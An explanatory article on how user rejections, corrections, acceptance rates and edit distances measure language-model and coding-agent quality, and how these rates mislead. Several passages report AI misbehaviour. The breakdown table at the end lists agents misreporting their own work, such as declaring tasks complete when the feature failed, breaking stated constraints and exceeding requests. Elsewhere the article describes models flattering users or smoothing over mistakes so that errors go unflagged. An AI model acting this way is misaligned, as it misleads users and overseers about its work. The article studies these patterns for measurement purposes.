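# User rejection and correction rates as a measure of language-model output quality

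## What a rejection rate measures

People often reject, undo or correct what language models produce. The rejection rate is the share of a model's outputs that they treat this way, and developers of chatbots and coding tools use it as a measure of quality. In one case, a developer asked a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and sent the original request again, word for word. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) includes this example from a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public.

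A rejection is a user action that refuses, undoes, stops or marks down an output, so interrupting the agent was a rejection. The repeated message was a correction, because the user was telling the agent what it should have been doing. An edit that the user makes by hand can also be a correction. An output is one answer, code suggestion, edit or completed agent turn that a model produced for a user. The rejection rate counts each output at most once, so the README episode adds only one to the count.

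Developers count rejections and corrections largely because they cost so little to collect. Hiring people to judge outputs is expensive, and the judges work on tasks that somebody else chose. A user who corrects a model judges its output for free. Rejections and corrections are also plentiful. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations from a public log of chatbot use and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 instances were praise. They plausibly suggest that this is because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanking the model brings no practical gain.

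Benchmarks, the fixed tests developers usually use to compare models, lean towards problems with a checkable solution. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific request to coding agents, at 18% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code. A count of user reactions includes this work, which a benchmark made of bug fixes leaves out.

There is evidence that corrections carry information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. With the complaint, the larger model addressed the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70%, and the smaller one in 53%, up from 26%. Another model scored the revisions and agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations, so the size of the gain is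 uncertain. It is more certain that feedback helps, because it also helped both models in a parallel test where the researchers planted the errors themselves and the scoring model agreed well with humans.

### Three meanings of "quality"

Users may reject an output because it is incorrect, because it doesn't fit what they wanted, or because they are dissatisfied with it. They often don't say which reason applies, and a single rejection rate counts them all together.

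Users can correct a model even when the text or code it produced has no faults. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Nothing was wrong with the recipe itself. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a user who corrects an agent for committing a code change (saving it to the project's history) too early, although the code may have been flawless.

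Satisfaction is even less closely tied to correctness. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failed chatbot conversations into recurring types. In one, which they call the confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In another, the silent mismatch, the model pursues a goal other than the user's, but the result is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. In both cases, the user may leave satisfied. Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined outputs that users had praised and found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests.

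Checking a rejection rate against errors requires a definition of error. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong by a stated standard. That standard may be narrow, such as whether the code passes its tests, or broad enough to include fit, such as whether a reviewer who has read the request thinks the output answers it. It must be independent of the user's satisfaction, because otherwise there would be nothing separate to compare the user's reaction with.

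### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the product invited the user to give, such as a click on a thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone infers from what the user did or wrote next. Liu and colleagues give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which only implies that the plot fell short. Papers use these terms differently. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues called an unprompted "that's wrong" explicit because the user states the judgement. It is implicit by the definition used here because the product didn't invite it.

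Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than implicit feedback but much scarcer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction. Search engines and recommender systems have long trained on implicit feedback for similar reasons.

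The 1–3% thumbs figure, the 77 conversations in 223 and the finding of Baumann and colleagues that users of the coding agent Claude Code interrupted or objected on about 50% of prompts are not directly comparable, because they have different denominators. The first is a share of users, the second a share of chatbot conversations and the third a share of prompts. The denominator can change the rate greatly. If a user sends one annoyed message in a single conversation of twenty turns, the rate is 5% by turn and 100% by conversation.

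### From an error to a recorded rejection

An error adds to the rejection rate only if the user notices it and reacts to it, and the system records the reaction. Each of these steps sometimes fails.

Users may reject or correct output that isn't wrong, because they misjudge it or change their minds. In their instructions for labelling developers' messages, Baumann and colleagues count a mid-task change of requirements as a correction, and one of their examples is "on second thought, skip the tests". That message would count as a correction even if the agent had written good tests.

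Whether a user notices an error depends on how hard it is to see and how closely the user looks. The confidence trap is a failure to notice errors. Such failures may also explain part of a pattern in the coding data. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer finally committed, a style known as vibe coding, 65% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 56% when human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues do not conclude that the vibe-coded work was better, since the higher survival rate may equally reflect less scrutiny.

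A user who notices an error may still say nothing. Potts and Sudhof's most common type of unsignalled failure is the walkaway, in which the conversation stops. Other users ignore the error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used for comparison a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 instances of user feedback. Even if each instance concerned a different error, users responded to fewer than a quarter of the errors. The counts don't show which errors users missed and which they ignored, and the chatbot is very old.

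Finally, the system may fail to record a user's reaction. Developers in the SWE-chat sessions deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had produced before committing the rest. A count based only on chat messages misses any deletion the developer didn't mention. The logging tool also never published sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, so the data omit the most complete rejections. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect their session success score, which averages 73 out of 100. If 30% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the true average would be 51.

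### The formula

Sensitivity, s, is the share of wrong outputs that draw a recorded rejection or correction. If users notice 80% of wrong outputs and object to 70% of those they notice, and the system records 90% of the objections, then s is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. The false-rejection rate, f, is the same share among outputs that were not wrong.

Now take N outputs with error rate e. Of these, eN are wrong, and a share s of them draw a recorded rejection. The other (1 − e)N are not wrong, and a share f of them draw one anyway. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the rejection rate r:

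r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

The same relation appears in older statistical work on imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equation for language models that grade other models' answers, and credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with the estimator obtained by solving it for e.

The rejection rate can be written as r = f + e·(s − f), where e is the model's error rate, s is the share of wrong outputs that users reject, and f is the share of right outputs that they reject. A model that never erred would still have a rejection rate of f. Each extra percentage point of error raises the rejection rate by only s − f percentage points. If users rejected right and wrong outputs equally often, the rate would carry no information about errors.

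Suppose a developer replaces version A of a model with version B. In this invented example, version A has an error rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false-rejection rate of 3%. Version B's figures are 12%, 25% and 2%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs that drew a rejection | 50 | 30 |
| Outputs not wrong that drew a rejection | 27 | about 18 |
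| All rejections | 77 | about 48 |
| Wrong outputs that drew no rejection | 50 | 90 |

The rejection rate falls from 7.7% to about 4.8%, which looks like a large improvement on a dashboard, but errors have risen by a fifth and unflagged errors have nearly doubled. Had only the error rate changed, the rejection rate would have risen to 8.6%. The fall in sensitivity more than offsets that rise, and the lower false-rejection rate brings the rejection rate down slightly further. A smaller fall in sensitivity, from 50% to 42% with f held at 3%, would still hide the extra errors by leaving the rejection rate unchanged. Sensitivity might fall because users check less as they come to trust a product, or because the new version words its mistakes more smoothly or flatters the user more.

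The coding data contain a rough real-life parallel. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded work, against 0.15 where human and agent shared the writing. Yet Baumann and colleagues report that developers objected after roughly 46% of prompts whichever way they worked. Vulnerabilities are a narrow kind of error, and the projects and people may differ between the groups. Still, a threefold difference in clear defects came with no visible difference in the rate of objections.

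A rejection rate of zero is no more reliable as a measure of quality. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge with a sensitivity of around 20% and concludes that, without independent human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate. The same arithmetic applies to user rejections.

### A rejection rate as a published score

Some researchers already publish user reactions as scores for models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* is a public collection of test results for AI systems, with 92 million responses to individual questions from 270 benchmarks. Nearly all the benchmarks are automated tests, but the *SWE-chat* entry uses developers' reactions to score 34 systems on 31,930 prompts from real coding sessions. An annotator model, meaning a language model that labels conversations, labels the developer's next message after each prompt. The system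 scores 1 if the developer accepted what it did and 0 if the developer pushed back.

The average of these scores is one minus a rejection rate, with prompts as the denominator, so the whole formula applies to it. A developer who overlooks a bug and moves on to the next task gives the agent a 1. The labels are also sometimes wrong. When Baumann and colleagues tested annotator models for the underlying dataset, the one they chose matched the human judgment on whether a message was pushback in 79 cases out of 100. A stronger model matched it in 83, but they judged the cheaper one better value for money.

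Whether the score is a good measure depends on what it is used to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of the lab's textbook on evaluating AI, calls an evaluation valid for a property when the property exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The lab describes the SWE-chat entry as measuring whether developers accept an agent's work, and the score very nearly meets the condition for that property by definition, apart from labelling mistakes. The case for its validity as a measure of correctness is weaker, because the score changes with how carefully developers check as well as with the error rate.

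The entry also includes a warning that it is "observational field data, not a controlled benchmark". Only one system answered each prompt, so no two agents did the same work for the same person. How often users object also depends on the task. In the SWE-chat data, developers pushed back on 74% of prompts about a program's visible interface, far above the overall rate. An agent whose users mostly want interface work could therefore score well below an equally good agent whose users mostly want something else.

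## Choosing which user actions to count

Products log many user actions that could count as rejections. Counting one more action can raise the sensitivity s and the false-rejection rate f, but cannot lower either. The rejection rate becomes more responsive to errors only if s rises by more than f.

### What each action may mean

Each of these actions is some evidence of a fault in the output, but users can also take any of them when the output was not wrong.

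| Action | Evidence that | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user disliked the answer enough to say so | The user is annoyed by the product's speed or rules |
| Regenerate | The answer was not good enough to use | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Dismissing a suggestion | The user had something else in mind | The user was already typing and never read it |
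| Undo | The user did not want the change | The user is comparing versions or trying another idea |
| Editing after acceptance | Part of the output was wrong or missing | The user has a different style, or is continuing the work |
| Refusing a tool call | The agent chose a wrong or risky step | The user prefers to run the command personally |
| Interrupting an agent | The agent was on the wrong track | The user already has what they need |
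| Abandoning the session | The user gave up | The user finished |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides direct evidence of why users interrupt an agent. It used the company's model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32% of cases, users were supplying a correction or missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Even the largest group does not consist only of agent mistakes, because the user may have forgotten to mention the missing context.

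Interruptions also depend on how people supervise an agent. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. New users more often approve each action before the agent takes it, so they have less reason to stop it midway. A product's interruption rate could therefore nearly double as its users gain experience, with no change in the model. Interruptions are also only a small share of users' objections. In the SWE-chat sessions, Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, and most of the other objections were written messages.

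When an agent asks for permission to do something, such as run a command, and is refused, the refusal belongs in the count only if a user made it. The log may also include refusals that no user made. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code lists configuration settings and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically, among the possible sources of an "accept" or "reject" decision.

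The choice of denominator also matters, because a user who has switched on automatic approval cannot refuse anything. Anthropic found full automatic approval in about 20% of newer users' sessions and over 40% of the most experienced users' sessions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that among developers who use the code editor Cursor, the share who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. A refusal rate that includes automatically approved calls will fall as automatic approval becomes more common.

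Dismissals are also ambiguous. According to AWS's documentation, its coding assistant Amazon Q counts an inline chat suggestion as dismissed if the user kept typing, or did something else, without explicitly accepting or rejecting it. That user may have found the suggestion poor or may never have looked at it. Pressing a key to hide a suggestion is better evidence that the user found it poor, so it is worth logging separately.

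Abandonment is even harder to interpret, and one experiment suggests it can be a poor guide to quality. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot to train a classifier that predicted whether the user would write back. They then generated 20 candidate replies at a time and chose the one that scored highest. Human judges liked the chosen replies no better than the chatbot's ordinary ones, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. Choosing replies likely to draw a long response worked better, with a 12-point lead over the ordinary replies. The failure may partly reflect a weak classifier, and it may not carry over to coding, since people chat socially for different reasons than they write code.

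### Acceptance rate in code completion

Code completion has the longest record of this kind of measurement. The editor shows a suggestion as the developer types, and the developer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown.

In an early study of GitHub Copilot, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), the average user in the sample reached about 13,100 points over four weeks where a completion might have been appropriate. Copilot showed a suggestion at about 1,870 of them, and the user accepted about 500. The acceptance rate was therefore 27% of suggestions shown, or about 4% of opportunities. Many developers simply typed past suggestions they didn't accept, so it would be a mistake to count the other 73% as rejections.

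The researchers matched these logs to a survey in which 2,047 users rated their own productivity with the tool. Acceptance rate correlated with the ratings at 0.24, higher than any other measure they tried. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes correlated at about zero. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggested that a rough template to tinker with may help a developer more than a correct line that only saves a few keystrokes.

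This is evidence that acceptance rate measures how helpful people find a tool. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the survey didn't ask whether the code was right. The correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, and users who like a tool may both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. The acceptance rate also varied while the model stayed the same, averaging 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends among users in the United States.

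The more serious weakness is that short, safe suggestions raise the acceptance rate. Suppose each line has an independent 80% chance of being what the developer wants, and developers accept a suggestion only if every line is right. One-line suggestions would have an acceptance rate of 80%, and five-line suggestions a rate of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yet the five-line suggestions would supply about 1.6 accepted lines each on average, about twice as many as the one-line suggestions.

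A developer could even raise the acceptance rate without changing the code users end up with. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and offer the parts one after the other. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. With the suggestions cut in half, each accepted suggestion becomes two, but a user who passes over the first half never sees the second, so the tool shows 127 suggestions and users accept 54. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to about 43%. For this reason, the researchers thought the rate was useful for comparing small changes to a model, but not when the way the tool presents suggestions has also changed.

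GitHub later described this problem in *The road to better completions*. It had originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short and simple suggestions. It now also tracks accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that developers accept and keep. A newer model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded with 35% less delay, so some of the improvement may have come from suggestions arriving before developers had typed past them.

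A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. GitHub reports that the November release of its next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes changes to existing code, raised the acceptance rate by 26.5% but showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. If these are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, developers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). The May release showed almost a fifth fewer suggestions, and by the same calculation the number accepted did not change. That may well have been an improvement, because developers had complained of too many suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone would have made it look larger than it was.

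### Measuring what users keep

Companies that make coding agents also use retention measures, which track an output after the user accepts it. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They treat a low rate as a sign that the user had to fix the code by hand or ask the agent to fix it.

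Metrics with similar names can measure very different things. Anthropic's analytics documentation defines "lines of code accepted" in Claude Code as the lines users accepted in their sessions, and the count does not track later deletions. A developer who accepts 200 lines and deletes them all an hour later adds 200 to this figure but nothing to a keep rate.

Counting retained characters partly solves the problem with short suggestions, because suggestions that contribute more useful text score higher. But it also rewards wordy suggestions that nobody trims. And, as with the vibe-coded work, code may survive because nobody checked it closely.

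### How much users edit a draft

When a model drafts a document for someone to finish, almost every draft may need some editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always needed to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. The share of drafts edited would then be close to 100% for both good and bad models. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, can still distinguish them.

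Machine translation researchers have long measured quality by how much a person has to edit the output. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) is the number of edits a person makes to correct a translation, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. The editors are told to make as few changes as possible, which keeps their personal taste out of the result. People editing drafts in ordinary work have no such instructions.

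Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians who used a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The tool's vendor divided the number of word-level edits by the number of words in the final note. The median was 9%, and physicians left 15% of the notes unedited. But the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which is hard to explain by draft quality alone.

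The physicians also rated a separate sample of 356 drafts for errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists edited the most, changing a median of 34% of words, compared with 8% in family practice. Yet they gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated. The numbers are small, with three specialists and 21 edited notes, but they fit the idea that heavy editing can reflect a specialty's conventions.

A small edit can correct a dangerous error. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, give the example of a draft that prescribed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra, which a clinician changed to "500 mg". In another note, a clinician shortened "right arm" to "R arm". The dose correction replaces two words and the abbreviation replaces one, so their edit distances are nearly equal. In a 300-word note, correcting the dose would change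 less than 1% of the words, while a rewrite for style could change a third of them.

Most edits concerned clinical content rather than style. Guo and colleagues classified 713 passages that clinicians had edited and found changes to tests, procedures or orders in 40%, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%. Abbreviations accounted for only 4.5%, and polite or empathetic phrasing for 3%. Some of the clinical edits added detail to a draft that was already right, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Sorting edits by subject still measures serious errors better than counting words, because reviewers can then look more closely at every change to a dose or diagnosis.

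The vendor's formula can also exaggerate how much of a draft was changed. If a physician cuts a 200-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, the formula divides 100 deletions by 100 final words and gives 100% changed, although half the draft remains word for word. The same may happen with patient messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a 103-word draft for which the physician sent a 59-word reply. Even if the physician only deleted 44 words and kept the rest, the formula would give about 75%.

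### Denominators

Developers can calculate a rejection rate per output shown, turn, session or user. Unlike the share of outputs that users reject, the share of sessions with at least one rejection rises with the length of the session. If each turn independently has a 10% chance of drawing a rejection, a ten-turn session has a 65% chance of containing at least one.

The choice of which action to count can reverse a comparison. Cursor's Insights Lab reports that about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents lead to a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), compared with more than four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns. Developers merge 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones, so the long conversations do worse per pull request. But they do about twice as well per conversation, since at least 47% of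 them end in merged code, compared with about 22% of the short ones.

Rates that pool everyone's outputs also give more weight to heavy users. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the median user saw 1,276 suggestions and the heaviest user saw 15,832, so the heaviest user counted about twelve times as much as the median user in a pooled rate. Calculating a rate for each user and averaging the results gives everyone equal weight, but makes the average sensitive to people who saw only a few suggestions.

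A developer measuring retention must also decide which of the model's lines to count. Baumann and colleagues report that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote reached a commit, or 65.4% if lines the agents themselves rewrote are excluded.

Counting lines is also risky because a single decision can remove many of them. If a developer deletes a 200-line file, a line count records that one rejection as 200. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of human and agent code to see how such choices affect the results. In 15 of 22 analyses, code from the autonomous agent Devin changed sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only 3 analyses showed this once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than after they shuffled the labels on the code. Code from agents that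 developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in almost every analysis, though the size of the difference depended on the researchers' choices.

### Time windows

The rate also depends on how long the developer waits before checking what the user kept. Ziegler and colleagues found that 64% of accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. When they also counted completions with small changes, up to a third of the text by edit distance, the figures were 86% and 76%.

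A short window misses errors that appear only when someone runs the code or a customer complains, while a long one counts changes unrelated to the original output, such as a redesign. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a completion would eventually become just part of the code, and that later changes would be weak evidence about the tool. Agent turns need a longer window than completions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that user feedback on Cursor's agent usually arrives in under an hour, and they expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer tasks. Studies of merged code use windows from three days to several months.

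A comparison of two versions should use the same time window for both. If version B came out last week, users have had only a week to delete its code, so comparing it with version A's code after a month would favor version B. A fair comparison would use both versions' seven-day figures.

### Four rates from one session

In this invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page to a website.

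| Turn | What the agent did | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the login code | Continued |
| 2 | Wrote the reset form | Accepted it |
| 3 | Asked to install an email library | Refused, preferring the existing one |
| 4 | Wrote the email code | Replied that the link should expire after an hour, as she had asked |
| 5 | Added the expiry time | Accepted it |
| 6 | Started running every test in the project | Interrupted to save time |
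| 7 | Ran only the relevant test | Continued |
| 8 | Wrote the error messages | Accepted them, then reworded them by hand |
| 9 | Added a link to the home page | Accepted it, then removed it ten days later in a redesign |
| 10 | Summarised the work | Closed the session |

Five turns (2, 4, 5, 8 and 9) produced code. The agent changed the code it had written in turn 4 when it added the expiry time, so that code counts as changed too.

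| Definition | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and interruptions, per turn | Turns 3 and 6 of 10 | 20% |
| All rejections and corrections during the session, per turn | Turns 3, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 | 40% |
| Code changed or removed within two weeks, per turn that produced code | Turns 4, 8 and 9 of 5 code turns | 60% |
| Sessions with at least one rejection or correction | 1 of 1 | 100% |

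With a ten-minute window, the third rate would fall to 40%, because the redesign would no longer count. If an error means that the agent failed to do what the developer had asked, the session contains one error, the missing expiry time in turn 4. The 20% rate counts only refusals and interruptions, so it leaves out that error and includes two outputs that were not errors by that definition.

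## Recognising corrections in what users write

Logs record when a user clicks undo, but written objections are harder to count because they can only be identified from the text of the message. People can read a few hundred messages and mark those in which the user rejects or corrects an output. For larger numbers, developers use an annotator model, and its mistakes cause errors in the measured rejection rate.

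### Types of feedback in chat

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided the feedback in chatbot conversations into five types. The last column of the table shows how often each type occurred among the 101 instances they found by hand. The example of rephrasing comes from Liu and colleagues, who use the same types.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | 37 |
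| Pointing out an error, with a correction | Objects and explains what to change | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | Objects and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have settled | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A rejection rate shouldn't include praise, but it's less clear whether it should include requests for clarification. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put these requests between praise and complaint, because asking for clarification suggests that the answer was heading in the right direction. These conversations contain 92 rejections and corrections if a developer counts the requests, and 68, about a quarter fewer, if not.

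Rephrasing is easy to miss because the user asks again without mentioning the answer. An annotator needs to see the earlier request to recognise the second one as a complaint.

Careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a message contains feedback. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each person marks half of all messages as feedback, they will agree on half by chance, so agreement on 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.70. Two annotators in the 2024 study reached 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on the same question and 0.60 when they also had to choose the type of feedback.

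### Rules for coding sessions

People send coding agents many instructions, and it can be hard to tell a new instruction from a complaint about the last result. Kim and colleagues wrote rules for *SWE-WhatIf* to decide whether a message pushes back on the agent.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Corrected | The user says the agent made a mistake, misunderstood or departed from the request, and wants it fixed |
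| Rejected | The user refuses, reverts or declines the agent's work or proposal, including a tool call |
| Interrupted | The user stops the agent before it finishes its turn |
| Redirected | The user changes the approach or the task because of what the agent did |
| None | The user accepts the work, gives the next step, answers the agent's question, adds information the agent could not have had, or asks for an explanation |

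Under these rules, a question counts as a correction if the user is doubting a choice the agent made or pointing to a case that its answer doesn't cover, but not if the user only wants to understand the code. Kim and colleagues also tell the annotator not to judge by tone alone, so a polite "could you put that back?" would count as a correction, while a curt "next" would not.

One approach counts a user's change of mind only if something the agent did prompted it. Baumann and colleagues sort written pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, with no separate label for a user who changes direction. Two teams following different rules could each label the same log correctly and report different rejection rates.

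### How a poor classifier distorts the rate

Early annotator models made many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand. It marked 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the real cases, which is its recall.

Yet the model's overall rate matched the rate researchers had found by hand. The model found feedback in 115,312 of 334,319 conversations, and the researchers found it in 77 of 223, both 34.5%. The false alarms and misses may have roughly cancelled out. The match is partly luck, because the two samples were filtered slightly differently, but it shows that a plausible total is poor evidence that the individual labels are correct.

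In a harder test, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and gave the whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model identified messages containing any feedback, including praise, with a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. Per 1,000 messages, 672 contained feedback, and the model flagged 394 but correctly flagged only 241. Counting the flagged messages would have given a feedback rate of 39% instead of 67%.

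Suppose a developer uses this classifier on a product where 500 of 1,000 messages contain feedback. With the same recall, it would catch about 179 of them. If its precision also stayed at 61.1%, it would flag about 293 messages (179 ÷ 0.611), giving a measured feedback rate of 29%. But precision depends on how common feedback is, because a product with less feedback has more messages that can be wrongly flagged.

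The false-alarm rate, the share of messages without feedback that the classifier flags anyway, is more likely to stay the same. In this test, it was 47% (153 of 328).

| Per 1,000 messages | Test by Liu and colleagues | Product with less feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with feedback | 672 | 500 |
| Flagged correctly | 241 | about 179 |
| Flagged wrongly | 153 | about 233 |
| All flagged messages | 394 | about 410 |
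| Reported rate | 39% | 41% |

The true rate has fallen by a quarter, but the reported rate rises slightly because the classifier flagged 47% of the messages without feedback and only 36% of those with feedback.

These test results are too uncertain to use for correcting anyone else's rejection rate. Liu and colleagues also scored the model on three labels (praise, complaint and neither) and report 55.4% accuracy, compared with 41.6% on the two-label question. Merging praise and complaint into one label cannot make a right answer wrong, so accuracy should not have been lower with two labels. The two tests probably counted messages differently. In the three-label test, precision for complaints was 29.9% and recall was 58.2%, so the model flagged almost twice as many complaints as there were, whereas the two-label test suggests a large undercount.

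About two-thirds of the sampled conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so feedback was more common in the sample than it would be in ordinary use.

Changing the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-4o-mini flagged 1.1 messages per conversation with the prompt from the 2024 study and 2.1 with the new prompt, which included worked examples. A developer who switched prompts mid-quarter would have seen the feedback rate nearly double, even if users wrote the same things.

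### What newer annotator models achieve

Newer models are better at recognising corrections, at least when users state their objections openly. The models that Baumann and colleagues compared as annotators agreed with the human label for developers' pushback about 80% of the time.

There is less evidence for ordinary chat. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 90 conversations, 30 of them real and 60 with a simulated user. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.80 for the absence of feedback and 0.78 for explicit praise. But it predicted explicit complaints, which matter most for a rejection rate, only 15 times, too few to judge how well it recognises them.

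In a much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. They counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back.

The model made two passes. In the first, it read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. It recorded each breakdown, with quotations as evidence. In the second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record, and it kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records (54%).

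The discarded records show the errors that a single pass makes. About 39% were criticisms of something the agent had done, although the developer had shown no displeasure. Another 36% were claims that the agent had failed to carry out an action that could have taken place outside the chat log. In a further 13%, a session that ended early was recorded as a failure.

Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be real breakdowns. The evidence on recall is weaker. Annotators rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. That suggests the model missed little, but it doesn't give the percentage of breakdowns the model found.

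The wording of the instructions again mattered greatly. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of reasons for discarding a record, the share of records kept in the second pass rose from 56% to 74%. Of the 30 extra records they checked, 27 were false. Switching models mattered less. On 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 valid breakdowns and GPT-5.4 found 340, a difference of about 6%.

How a study defines a correction can greatly change the rate it reports. Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, where developers work with the agent in a text terminal. Over two-thirds of those sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, for which Baumann and colleagues had reported pushback in 41% of turns. Much of the eightfold gap probably comes from what each team counted. Baumann and colleagues label individual messages, while Tang and colleagues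 count breakdowns, each of which can include several messages and must pass a check of its evidence.

### Seven forms of breakdown

Tang and colleagues also sorted the breakdowns by what went wrong. One breakdown can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38% | The developer wanted a minimal database change and the agent planned a full migration |
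| Misreading the developer's intent | 27% | The developer asked for pages and got endless scrolling |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 23% | The agent declared all ten tasks complete, and the feature then failed |
| Faulty implementation | 18% | The agent wrote a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 12% | The agent blamed old settings for errors that were in the current code |
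| Doing more than the developer asked | 10% | The developer asked why a slide was landscape and the agent changed it |
| Faulty command or tool use | 3% | The agent used a command separator that the developer's terminal did not accept |

Only some of these forms concern code quality. An agent can break a constraint or overstate its progress while writing code that passes every test.

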